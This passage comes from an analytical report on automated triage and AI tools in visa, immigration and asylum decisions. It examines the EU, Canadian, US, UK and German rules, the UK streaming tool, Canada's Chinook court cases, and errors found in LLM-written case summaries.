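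The omission is defensible, because an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere and a legislature should be slow to regulate how researchers judge one another. But the omission leaves oversight in peer review to the venues' own rules.

### The delay to December 2027

Even for visas, most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

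A high-risk system already in use before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030. The text is better read as giving this extra time only to older systems, so a visa system of a new design introduced in 2028 would have to comply at once. Cooley's summary instead gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems generally.

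The grace period covers a type and model, including copies installed later. If one consulate lawfully has a risk-scoring product in service in November 2027, another could install the same unchanged product in 2029 and not have to meet Article 14 until August 2030. This gives governments a reason to buy early. AI components of the EU's large migration databases, including the Visa Information System, have a separate deadline at the end of 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

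In the meantime, the GDPR and the Act's bans on certain practices apply. The ban on social scoring could cover a system that rates migrants' general trustworthiness over time and across different contexts. The regulation also relaxed the duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. This is the Act's main requirement about the competence of visa officers who use AI until late 2027 at the earliest.

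### Canada's four levels

Canada combines the two kinds of rule in one directive and adjusts the mix according to the stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal institutions, including the immigration department, IRCC. It took effect in 2019 and applies to systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an archived copy of the April 2023 version. The government amended it again in June 2025 but kept its four-level structure.

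The 2023 text covers any system used to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". It defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces human judgement, so it includes tools that only advise an officer. It excludes systems in a test environment.

The department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into production. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, and the requirements in the 2023 text increase with the level.

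| Level | Expected impact of the decision | Who may decide | Approval needed | Staff preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | None | Documentation |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department | Documentation and courses |
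| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which a person can intervene before the final decision. At every level, the department must test for bias and monitor outcomes.

A hypothetical tool might read visitor visa applications, estimate whether each applicant will leave Canada on time, and recommend approval or refusal. Level I is implausible for this tool because a refusal stops someone from travelling. There is a good argument for Level II, because a refused tourist can apply again within weeks. At Level II, the department would have to post a plain-language notice that it uses the system, have at least one outside expert review the system, and publish the findings. But the directive would let the software refuse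 people with no officer involved. In practice, IRCC's own position that only an officer can refuse an application prevents this.

The argument for Level III is that some applicants, such as someone refused a visa to see a dying parent, can't undo the loss by reapplying, and that earlier refusals can count against later applications. If the department accepted this, an officer would have to make the final decision and the deputy head would have to approve the system. Level IV would fit a tool whose recommendations led to permanent consequences, such as someone's return to a country where they face persecution. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, would have to approve the tool, and at least two experts would have to review it.

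The tool receives one level, although its decisions affect people very differently. A department will arrive at Level II if it considers the typical tourist, and at a higher level if it considers the worst-affected applicants. The department that operates the tool also completes the assessment, so it has some incentive to consider the tourist. Publishing the assessment is a check on this, and IRCC has published one for its real triage tool. An institution that breaks the directive faces internal measures under financial administration law, so an applicant who wants a remedy still has to challenge the visa decision itself.

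The quality of a human final decision under the directive also depends on the person who makes it. The directive does not set a minimum time per file or require the officer to form a view before seeing the recommendation.

### American agencies and AI companies' terms

The United States has relied on instructions to its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight and intervention suited to the use, and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice that would increase overall risk or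 create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

The phrase "principal basis" is more open to argument than the EU's list. A department could argue that its visa officers treat a risk score as one factor among many, so the score is not a principal basis for refusal. An outsider would need the officers' records to know whether that is true or whether they follow the score almost every time. In the EU the same score would be high-risk either way.

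AI companies also set conditions that can apply when a government or a conference builds a tool on a commercial LLM. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including migration, without human review. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields without human supervision. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review outputs in fields such as law, health care and academic admissions before they were finalised, but only where the product served consumers directly. None of the three companies' policies named the peer review of papers.

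A requirement of human review before a decision involves a person in every case, while "supervision" could mean someone who watches the system and steps in occasionally. OpenAI's rule was therefore stricter about an automated visa refusal than Canada's directive is at Level II. But these are contract terms, which a company can rewrite at any time, and a refused applicant has no contract with the company. The company also usually sees only the text that goes into and out of its model, which does not show whether an officer read the result before refusing the visa.

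## Sorting visa applications before an officer decides

Visa offices triage applications because they receive far more than their officers can examine closely. The UK processed about 2.9 million in the year to March 2016, according to *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017). Software scores each application or applies a set of rules to it, and the result determines which lane it enters. In a quick lane, an officer may spend a few minutes on the application. In an intensive lane, the officer may also verify documents, telephone the applicant's employer or interview the person hosting the visit.

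The lane an application is sorted into can affect whether the applicant gets a visa. Governments tend to present triage as a way to manage workload, because an officer still signs every refusal.

### How the lane changes the result

Closer scrutiny of an application tends to turn up more reasons for refusal. The software's rating may also lead to confirmation bias, in which an officer who knows that a file was marked as risky looks for evidence that confirms the rating and discounts evidence against it.

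In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for visas, and the same share of each group would overstay. The tool wrongly rates group B as riskier, so it sends 60% of group B to the intensive lane, compared with 20% of group A. Officers refuse 30% of the files in the intensive lane and 4% in the quick lane.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the intensive lane | 200 | 600 |
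| Refused there (30%) | 60 | 180 |
| Sent to the quick lane | 800 | 400 |
| Refused there (4%) | 32 | 16 |
| Total refused | 92 (9.2%) | 196 (19.6%) |

Group B's refusal rate is more than double group A's, although the groups are equally risky. Officers treated the groups the same within each lane, so an audit that compared refusals lane by lane would find nothing wrong.

A defender of triage could dispute the example's assumption that officers refuse the same share of intensive files from both groups. If the tool picks out the riskiest people within each group, group B's intensive lane will contain many more low-risk people than group A's, so officers who judged every file correctly would refuse a smaller share of that lane. The two groups would end up with equal refusal rates, and the tool's mistake would harm group B only by delaying its applications. So the harm depends on how well officers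 can correct for the sorting, and they are unlikely to manage this if they work quickly and can see the rating.

The refusals can also bias the next version of the tool. If the visa office trains a new model on these 2,000 decisions and treats each refusal as a sign of risk, the model will rate people in group B as about twice as risky as people in group A. Nothing in the data will correct this, because refused applicants don't travel and nobody finds out whether they would have gone home on time.

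What happens next depends on how the office uses the model. If it sends every group with a refusal rate above 15% to the intensive lane and everyone else to the quick lane, group B's refusal rate will rise to 30% and group A's will fall to 4%, which will make the model look right. The office will do less damage if it keeps 800 places in the intensive lane and shares them out in proportion to past refusals. Group B will then get about 544 places instead of 600, and the gap will shrink by a little over a quarter each round, though the error will still harm several rounds of applicants before it fades.

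A visa office could detect the problem by sending a random sample of each group to the intensive lane, whatever the tool recommends. In this example, officers would refuse 30% of both samples, which would show that the model was wrong about group B.

### The UK's red, amber and green ratings

The UK's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, began rolling out a system of this kind in 2015. Its "streaming tool" rated visa applications green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. The early version used yes/no questions. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes a later version, a database that added up scores for the applicant's nationality, for immigration abuses by similar people in the past year, and for details such as occupation, sponsor, age and travel history.

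David Bolt, then the independent inspector of the UK's borders and immigration system, obtained figures for visit visas decided in Croydon, south London, in January and February 2017. The last column shows how many decisions managers there expected a trained officer to make each day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Decisions expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 |
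| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 |

These targets allow roughly six minutes for a green file and 17 for a red one. In late 2016, officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes each.

An accurate tool would also produce a gap in refusal rates, so the gap alone does not show that the ratings caused refusals. The Home Office could have tested this by giving officers the same files with and without the colours, but neither of Bolt's reports describes such a test.

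There was other evidence that the ratings influenced officers. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to justify them. The system of checks also made it easier to agree with the tool. Under the rules in force by 2020, an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when checks had found nothing adverse. An officer who followed the rating could usually decide the application alone. In Croydon, more than 3,600 decisions went against the rating in those two months of 2017, and the office had only five managers to check them. Bolt warned that the tool risked becoming a "de facto decision-making tool", a claim the Home Office strongly rejected.

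Some evidence supported the Home Office's position. Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, so they were not refusing on colour alone. During the later inspection, Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after finding the evidence of work, income and purpose sufficient. Bolt concluded that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, but was less sure that they considered each green one on its merits, since they granted 99.5% of green applications from African visitors, compared with 55% of red ones. Staff at all four offices the inspectors visited voiced some concern that colleagues relied too heavily on the tool and were losing the skill of assessing risk themselves.

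The ratings were also fairly crude. Staff in Croydon said that temporarily deleting a single question had turned some green cases amber. An internal Home Office review of Indian applications in September 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of the reds and 88% of the ambers, and it concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Most applicants the tool had marked as high risk therefore got a visa, after a slower and more sceptical process.

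### The legal challenge and the tool that followed

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the streaming tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and the law. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by nationality but lets ministers authorise closer examination of visa applications from particular countries, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the authorisation covered only the amount of scrutiny, so the case depended on whether the ratings also affected the decisions. Foxglove argued that they did, citing confirmation bias, the gap in success rates and Bolt's warning.

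The challengers also argued that the tool was irrational because its own results fed back into it. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, whose applications automatically received a red rating. It could add a nationality to the list after enough "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and illegal work. Red applications were more likely to be refused, so being on the list led to refusals that could keep a nationality on it. The list was similar to the cutoff rule in the invented example, although it also drew on evidence of misconduct.

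Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that academic and non-profit organisations told Foxglove they had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to the UK. Refusal statistics would miss this further effect. Foxglove was a party to the dispute and gives no numbers, but applicants who expect a refusal have a reason not to pay the fee.

The Home Office withdrew the tool on 7 August 2020, before the court heard the case, and denied that the tool was discriminatory. Foxglove calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, but no judge ruled on the arguments about confirmation bias or feedback, so it set no precedent on either.

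The first replacement used no nationality data. Staff checked whether the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland or lived in certain European countries, had been in work for two years, was spending no more than 10% of their annual income on the trip, and planned to stay for less than a month. An application that met at least three of these conditions went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior one. The Home Office brought back a list of nationalities in October 2021 and partly automated the process the next month, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023).

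David Neal, Bolt's successor, found the new tool a clear improvement. A manager told the inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". Officers now said that they ignored the routing, and in 81 of 100 sampled files the inspectors were completely satisfied that it had not influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer's notes said that the routing had been taken into account, which staff described as standard wording. Removing the colours seems to have helped, though the sample is small and files don't reliably show what an officer was thinking.

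In one week, staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forged documents in applications that the tool had sent for extra checks, notably more than before the tool was introduced. This is the best argument for triage, because officers who checked every file equally would probably miss many of these forgeries.

But some of the old problems remained. A nationality's refusal rate for false information or deception could still help put it on the list. These refusals are better evidence of wrongdoing than ordinary ones, but officers will still find more forgeries where they look harder. One of the tool's risk profiles covered a nationality because about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, though about 94% had not.

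The sorting also still delayed applicants. Of the applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022, the Home Office resolved about 92% of the non-complex ones within its 15-day standard, but only 50% of the complex ones, although both groups had paid the same fee. At one office, staff had to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior colleague. This rule was not in the official policy, and the inspectors could find no clear legal basis for it. Neal nonetheless judged that the Home Office was, on balance, meeting its equality duties.

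### Suggestions about whom to remove

The Home Office uses another system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), mainly for enforcement rather than visa applications. It processes immigration records and suggests what caseworkers might do next. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that IPIC applies business rules, which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions, so that staff spend less time searching for the next case. Its suggestions can concern removal from the country, so a wrong one is potentially more serious than sorting a tourist's visa application incorrectly.

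IPIC has been in use since 2019–20, and the government maintains that an official reviews every recommendation, according to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns*. After a long freedom of information request, the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents showing that the system uses ethnicity, health markers and criminal records, among other data. People are not told that the system has processed their case.

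Privacy International fears that caseworkers will rubber-stamp the suggestions because this is "so much easier" than examining them critically and rejecting them, according to The Justice Gap's *Migrants’ rights campaigners call for end to use of ‘robo-caseworker’ AI tool*. The worry is reasonable because the streaming tool's checks favoured agreement. But it is a prediction, and the government's assurance that a person reviews each case doesn't address it. Neither side has offered figures on how often caseworkers reject suggestions or whether they reject the incorrect ones.

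In October 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group criticised the secrecy around IPIC and other Home Office tools. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions and that the department plans to publish updated results on how its tools perform, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

### Canada's rules from past decisions

Canada began using machine learning to triage visitor visa applications in 2018, starting with online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a ministerial briefing note from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada.

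IRCC uses machine learning to find patterns in officers' past decisions, then turns these patterns into fixed "if-then" rules. A hypothetical rule might treat someone as routine if they have visited Canada before and left on time. The rules, rather than the model, then sort new applications by complexity and approve the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. IRCC reports using this approach to assess more than 7 million applications across its programmes. Fixed rules are easier to inspect than a model that keeps adapting, but they can carry over any bias in the past decisions they are based on.

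Canada publishes an impact assessment of the system, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, examines the assessment closely. The assessment places the system at Level II of four, meaning moderate impact, and rates its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department justifies this mainly by saying that the system only sorts files and approves people, while officers make every refusal.

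The invented example weakens that reasoning, because officers made every refusal there too. The reasoning would hold if Canadian officers refused the same people whichever lane their files came from. The department has tried to ensure this by hiding the system's analysis and rules from the officers who decide, which is a better safeguard than the UK's coloured ratings. An officer can still notice that the system has not approved an applicant's eligibility, so IRCC trains officers on this point. Hiding the analysis also doesn't address the extra time an officer may spend on a complex file.

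The National Research Council, a federal research body outside the department, reviewed the model and called its method "excellent, simple and clear". The model is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions. Refusals are fairly rare, so the developers trained the model on only a share of the approvals, which would otherwise outnumber the refusals too heavily. The reviewers endorsed retraining every three months and suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

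The review mainly covered the modelling, not how officers decide cases, so it is good evidence that the department built the model competently but weak evidence that the past decisions were sound. There is reason to worry about those decisions, because Jagannathan reports that a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias was a factor in low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans. Study permits are a different programme, but the same department decides them.

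Das and colleagues note that the assessment mentions bias testing by gender but does not substantially address how nationality or wealth might shape decisions. The department also did not publish much of the material behind its safeguards, so outsiders cannot check it.

Another Canadian tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, takes a better approach to training data. Since 2023 it has looked for risk patterns in cases where officers confirmed that someone had tried to misuse a programme, for example with fraudulent documents. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada does not share the tool's results directly with the officers who decide individual applications. A confirmed forgery is much stronger evidence of misuse than a refusal, but the tool can learn only from fraud that officers looked for.

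### What applicants make of it

Das and colleagues compared these official documents with applicants' own accounts. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which dealt specifically with temporary resident visas and covered refusals, delays, and when and how to apply. The researchers read and coded the roughly 160 posts in these three topics, about 5% of the collection.

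They describe three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience:

- **Epistemic.** The department's reviewers can inspect the decision tree, but applicants can't see how it applies to them, so they infer the criteria from one another's results. One poster described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds, despite reporting 1,500 Canadian dollars. The poster's question, "Is this not enough?", gave the study its title.
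- **Jurisdictional.** The department presents the process as uniform, while applicants suspect that nationality, visa office or travel history affects their treatment. Some asked whether holding a US visa would speed things up.
- **Temporal-relational.** The impact assessment treats the effects as moderate and reversible, but a delay can make someone miss a wedding or a job. One woman wanted her parents with her for a birth in November, after the department had already refused them once.

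The third finding is the strongest challenge to the Level II rating, because it doesn't depend on applicants guessing correctly about the software. Granting a visa later does not undo the harm if the parents have missed the birth. The other two findings are evidence of confusion and suspicion, but they can't show that the triage system treated anyone unfairly. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and they rarely mentioned the algorithm. Some of their complaints may be about officers' judgement or backlogs, which would exist without any software.

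In reply, IRCC said it trains officers to assess every application fairly and consistently "regardless of country of origin", Jagannathan reports. It described its tools as "primarily rules-based" and said that people supervise them and that the tools neither make decisions nor change them. It also pointed to its published assessments and its register of AI systems, and said refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

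The tools approve eligibility automatically, so the claim that they make no decisions seems true only if "decision" means the final one. Written reasons explain the officer's refusal but not the earlier sorting. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told Jagannathan that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application, and that officers who know a file is high-risk tend to look for reasons to refuse it. But in thousands of cases, Moayyed has seen risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times. The department may indeed keep its analysis from officers, or officers may just not write it down.

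No independent review has yet tested whether Canada's triage produces uneven results. The department could begin by publishing refusal rates for each lane by nationality, along with the time officers spend on each file. It could then send a random sample of routine files through the full process to see how many more of them officers refuse.

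## When an officer works from software's account of a case

Triage determines how closely an officer looks at an application. Other software affects what the officer sees when they open it. It may lay out the applicant's details in a spreadsheet, summarise an interview or draft the notes that explain a refusal. Suppose a 38-year-old accountant applies to study data science in Canada and encloses a letter from her employer promising to promote her afterwards. If the officer's screen shows her age, savings and existing degree but not the letter, her plan looks odd and refusing her seems sensible, and the officer has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

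It is hard to say whether that officer has considered the application. Few visa offices could meet a rule that officers read every page, and people skim paper files too. A rule that an officer only has to open the file and sign the result would be worthless as a safeguard. Courts tend to apply a standard between these two and ask whether the officer dealt with the evidence that mattered. Judges can't watch an officer read, so they mostly infer this from the written reasons.

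### Chinook

Canada's best-known example, Chinook, is a tool built on Microsoft Excel and contains no AI. It displays information from the immigration department's case management system in a more convenient form, and helps officers organise files and prepare reasons. According to the International Bar Association, the department, IRCC, maintains that Chinook has no built-in decision-making algorithms and does not recommend outcomes.

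Even specialists sometimes group Chinook with AI. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) describes it as an automated tool that IRCC uses to triage applications. The confusion doesn't help applicants, because the claim that an AI system refused them is easy to rebut. A better complaint is that the officer saw only part of the file, since a spreadsheet can leave out the accountant's letter as easily as an LLM can.

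### Five cases in the Federal Court

Canada's Supreme Court ruled in *Vavilov* (2019) that an official decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. The Federal Court applied that standard to five challenges involving Chinook between 2023 and 2024.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that IRCC had used AI, through Chinook, to refuse a work permit. Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. The court held that the reasonableness of a refusal does not depend on whether AI was involved.

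The applicant in *Raja* (2023) argued more narrowly that Chinook made the process unfair because it could extract information and generate notes faster than an ordinary review would allow. The court rejected this too. Raja had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to omit a key consideration or had denied him a hearing. Justice Ahmed added that Chinook is not meant to assess evidence.

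In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a refused study permit consisted largely of stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. Justice Grammond held that stock phrases are not improper in themselves, but that the court must be satisfied the officer thought about the facts and must be able to understand the conclusion. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside.

*Khosravi* (2023) is closest to the accountant's situation. The applicant had explained her study plan and career change in some detail, and the officer's reasons did not meaningfully respond to her explanation. Justice Grammond set the refusal aside without finding that Chinook had caused the error. But he acknowledged that a tool may give an officer a truncated view of an application, which may make the resulting decision unreasonable.

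In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer doubted that a proposed course made sense for the applicant, despite detailed evidence linking it to earlier education, work and business plans. Justice Battista set aside the refusal because the officer had not explained why the doubts outweighed this evidence. The applicants had also argued that Chinook restricted the officer's discretion and that they knew too little about its role, but the court did not accept that Chinook's involvement was sufficiently connected to the error.

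The resulting rule is that a challenger must tie the tool to an actual error, such as a failure to consider important evidence. There is a good argument for this rule, because a refusal should be judged on its soundness, not on whether the officer used a spreadsheet or paper.

But under this rule, the argument about the tool will rarely affect the outcome, and it did not succeed in any of the five cases. Applicants who can show that the reasons ignored important evidence win without mentioning Chinook. Otherwise, they will rarely be able to prove what the software did. Karas calls this the "black box" problem, since applicants bear the burden of proof but often cannot get the information they need. Some of that information may have been deleted. In *Mehrara*, the court decided that it could review the refusal without the material Chinook had generated, but cautioned that systematically deleting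 such material may not be best practice, particularly where it includes risk indicators.

The court's method also favours applicants whose officers write badly. In *Safarian*, the stock phrases and faulty logic were visible in the written reasons. If an officer overlooked the same evidence but gave specific, plausible reasons, a judge would have much less basis for finding the error.

### Why so many refusals reach the court

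Immigration lawyers say tools like these have lowered the quality of decisions, and cite the court's growing caseload as evidence. Global News reports that the number of immigration cases was in line with the previous decade's trend in 2020, then rose to 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025. Most are not refugee cases. About 6,600 more were filed in the first quarter of 2026, so the caseload may have levelled off near its 2025 level.

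The lawyers think this happens because officers now spend less time on each file and miss things. An officer refused a client of Nalini Reddy, a lawyer in Winnipeg, because the client's family ties in Canada suggested that she would overstay. The client's partner is Canadian, but her children, other family and friends are all in the Philippines. Reddy says such mistakes used to be unusual and are now common.

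The government attributes the rise to volume. The immigration minister's press secretary, Taous Ait, said applications exceed the available places and that the department has decided record numbers of them, so more people have a refusal to contest. Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, also linked the surge to the number of people trying to come to Canada and said the court lacked resources. Jacqueline Bonisteel, one of the critics, agrees that demand and tighter immigration limits could explain part of the rise.

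Both explanations could be true, and software could be partly responsible under either. If it lets officers decide more files, they will refuse more people in a given year, and more cases will reach the court even if each decision is as good as before. The caseload figures can't show whether decisions got worse. Better evidence would be the share of refusals that applicants challenge, and the share of those challenges that succeed, over the same years.

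Winning in court is also a limited remedy, because the judge normally sends the application back for another decision. Andrew Koltun, a lawyer in Ontario, won a review for an Afghan refugee whose evidence the first officer had not fully examined. The second decision copied the first one's reasons and repeated the mistake, so the client had to go back to court.

### Summaries written by generative AI

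Unlike Chinook, an LLM writes a new account of the file, so it can introduce false statements as well as omit true ones.

This seems to have happened in the Canadian refusal with the invented job duties. The case, which the Toronto Star reported in March 2026, concerned a woman's application for permanent residence, according to Jagannathan. Many skilled-worker programmes compare an applicant's duties with an official description of the occupation, so an invented duty can cause a valid application to be refused.

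IRCC says that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. Yet Ait lists "generating summaries for officers" among the department's uses of AI. These statements are consistent only if reading a summary is not part of deciding. IRCC also says in its strategy that its tools never recommend a refusal, but a summary can cause a refusal without recommending one. One case can't show how often this happens. This case came to light because the applicant could read the false details. If a summary had instead left out something true, she might never have found out.

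The UK's Home Office piloted two LLM tools, one that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews and one that finds and summarises its policy guidance on applicants' home countries. In an evaluation published in April 2025, it estimated that the interview summaries saved about 23 minutes per case and the policy search about 37. But it removed about 9% of the interview summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Fewer than half of the caseworkers who tried the summaries said the tool gave them the correct information.

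At those rates, using the software for 1,000 interviews would save about 380 hours and produce 90 faulty summaries. Checking every summary against its transcript will use up much of the saved time, but checking only the summaries that look wrong will miss faulty ones that read well. References to the transcript help caseworkers catch false statements but not omissions, because omitted information has no reference.

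A tired caseworker reading a long transcript will also miss things. A fair test would therefore give the same cases to caseworkers with and without the summaries and compare the quality of their decisions as well as the time they took. According to UA.News, the Home Office has promised updated results for its tools, which could include such a comparison.

Errors matter more in asylum cases than in most visa cases, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. Asylum decisions also depend heavily on credibility. PRO ASYL, a German refugee organisation, points out in its submission *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) that trauma often causes inconsistencies in an applicant's account. Even an accurate summary could make an honest applicant look like a liar if it listed the inconsistencies but left out the hesitation or distress around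 them. In March 2026 legal experts warned that the Home Office's use of AI in assessing asylum claims may be unlawful, according to ECRE's *UK*, a briefing from a European network of refugee organisations.

An evaluation of approved tools also misses any others that staff use on their own initiative. *Großbritannien*, an article in the partisan Austrian weekly ZurZeit, quotes John Tuckett, the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, as saying he found evidence of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews.

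AI summaries have reached the appeal stage too. British immigration judges, who face a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, are allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The tool can outline a case, summarise the evidence, build a timeline and list the issues in dispute. Judges may not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for their rulings, but they may ask it whether a draft decision has dealt with all the evidence, which could catch some of the omissions that worry critics. If a caseworker and an appeal judge both work from AI summaries that omit the same detail, however, the appeal would not correct the first mistake.

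### Germany's draft law

Germany is writing a law for this kind of AI before using it widely. On 29 July 2026, the cabinet approved the AI Migration Administration Act, a bill that covers visas, residence permits and asylum (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, 2026).

The bill would let authorities use applicants' personal data to develop, train and test AI systems. This can include sensitive data, such as religion or health, subject to safeguards. Authorities could also analyse completed cases for patterns in how officials decide them, which the bill calls procedural monitoring. If officials reasonably doubt a statement that matters to the decision, they could use software to compare it with public information on the internet, though not with biometric data.

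The government says in its introduction to the bill that staff remain fully responsible for examining and deciding each case, and that automated procedures neither replace the legal assessment nor shape decisions in a binding way. This does not rule out non-binding influence, since a summary or a warning can influence an officer who is free to ignore it.

The proposed statutory provisions don't include that general assurance. They require officials to evaluate the results of an internet comparison themselves, but set no similar rule for the output of the systems that authorities would train. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict refusals made without meaningful human involvement, and the bill doesn't appear to authorise such refusals.

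The explanatory notes suggest that these systems could do much more than organise files. Developers are to teach them the conditions for deciding an asylum application, which statements satisfy those conditions, and how to check the evidence. According to the notes, findings from procedural monitoring should also influence how intensively officials examine future cases. The bill forbids using the results for profiling, but officials can hardly apply a general pattern to a new case without matching the applicant to it. Matching by hand might fall outside the GDPR's definition of profiling, but it would make little difference to the applicant.

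The case for the bill is that offices are short of staff and apply the law inconsistently, which is unfair because similar applicants get different answers depending on where they apply. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026), Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry told a parliamentary hearing that the gain in legally informed decisions clearly outweighs the danger that officials will carelessly follow an AI suggestion. He was estimating the effects of systems that mostly don't exist yet.

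In *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*, Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026) accept that staff shortages are real but question the claim that applications keep rising. First-time asylum requests fell from 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025. They also object that the government presents AI as the only option and as costing nothing extra. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundeskabinett*, associations of local authorities support the aim of reducing the workload of immigration offices but consider the cost estimate unrealistic.

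Critics mainly fear that decisions will become machine-made in practice. PRO ASYL's comment on the June draft describes a person who formally decides but no longer examines the facts. *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* quotes Arian Henning of the Max Planck Institute, who warned that the human could act as the machine's fig leaf, and reports a joint warning by more than 30 organisations. At the hearing, Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic charity Caritas saw considerable potential in specialised AI that helps staff apply complicated law, but said that a final human decision is not enough without reliable checks. Alexander Steen, a computer scientist, added that clear explanations alone won't stop people from adopting wrong suggestions.

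These critics cannot yet show that German officials would defer to AI, because that depends on the systems and on how much time officials get. But the government relies on these officials as its main safeguard while arguing that they have too little time for their files. It says AI will solve this by freeing up their time. That would work if offices spent the saved time on checking, but the bill does not require them to.

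The explainer *Automatisiert ins Risiko* reported on 26 November 2026 that parliament was still debating the bill. The Bundestag's interior committee had held its hearing three days earlier. The Auswärtiges Amt (2025), Germany's foreign ministry, had hoped that the Bundestag would pass a law by the summer recess of 2026. Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights warned of a gap in protection until the AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems apply.

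### Reasons and the right to an explanation

A refused applicant can contest an error only if something reveals it. Applicants usually have to rely on the written reasons, but these describe the officer's thinking and may not mention the material the officer worked from. Cassandra Fultz, a Canadian immigration consultant quoted by Jagannathan, regularly sees refusals that state only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay". The applicant cannot tell from this whether the officer misread a document, relied on a bad summary or never saw the evidence. The officer's notes, which IRCC now sends with most refusals, should help in some cases if they record more than the stock phrase.

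Governments sometimes have a reason to withhold details about the software they use. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software that estimates where applicants come from by analysing their speech. According to PRO ASYL, the office refused a request for the pictures shown in the test because applicants could use them to adjust their answers. That is a fair reason not to publish a test in advance, but a weaker reason to keep an applicant from learning how the software reached a result that counted against them, since they then cannot rebut it.

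EU law gives people a right to an explanation when a decision is automated. The leading case is the Court of Justice's ruling of February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

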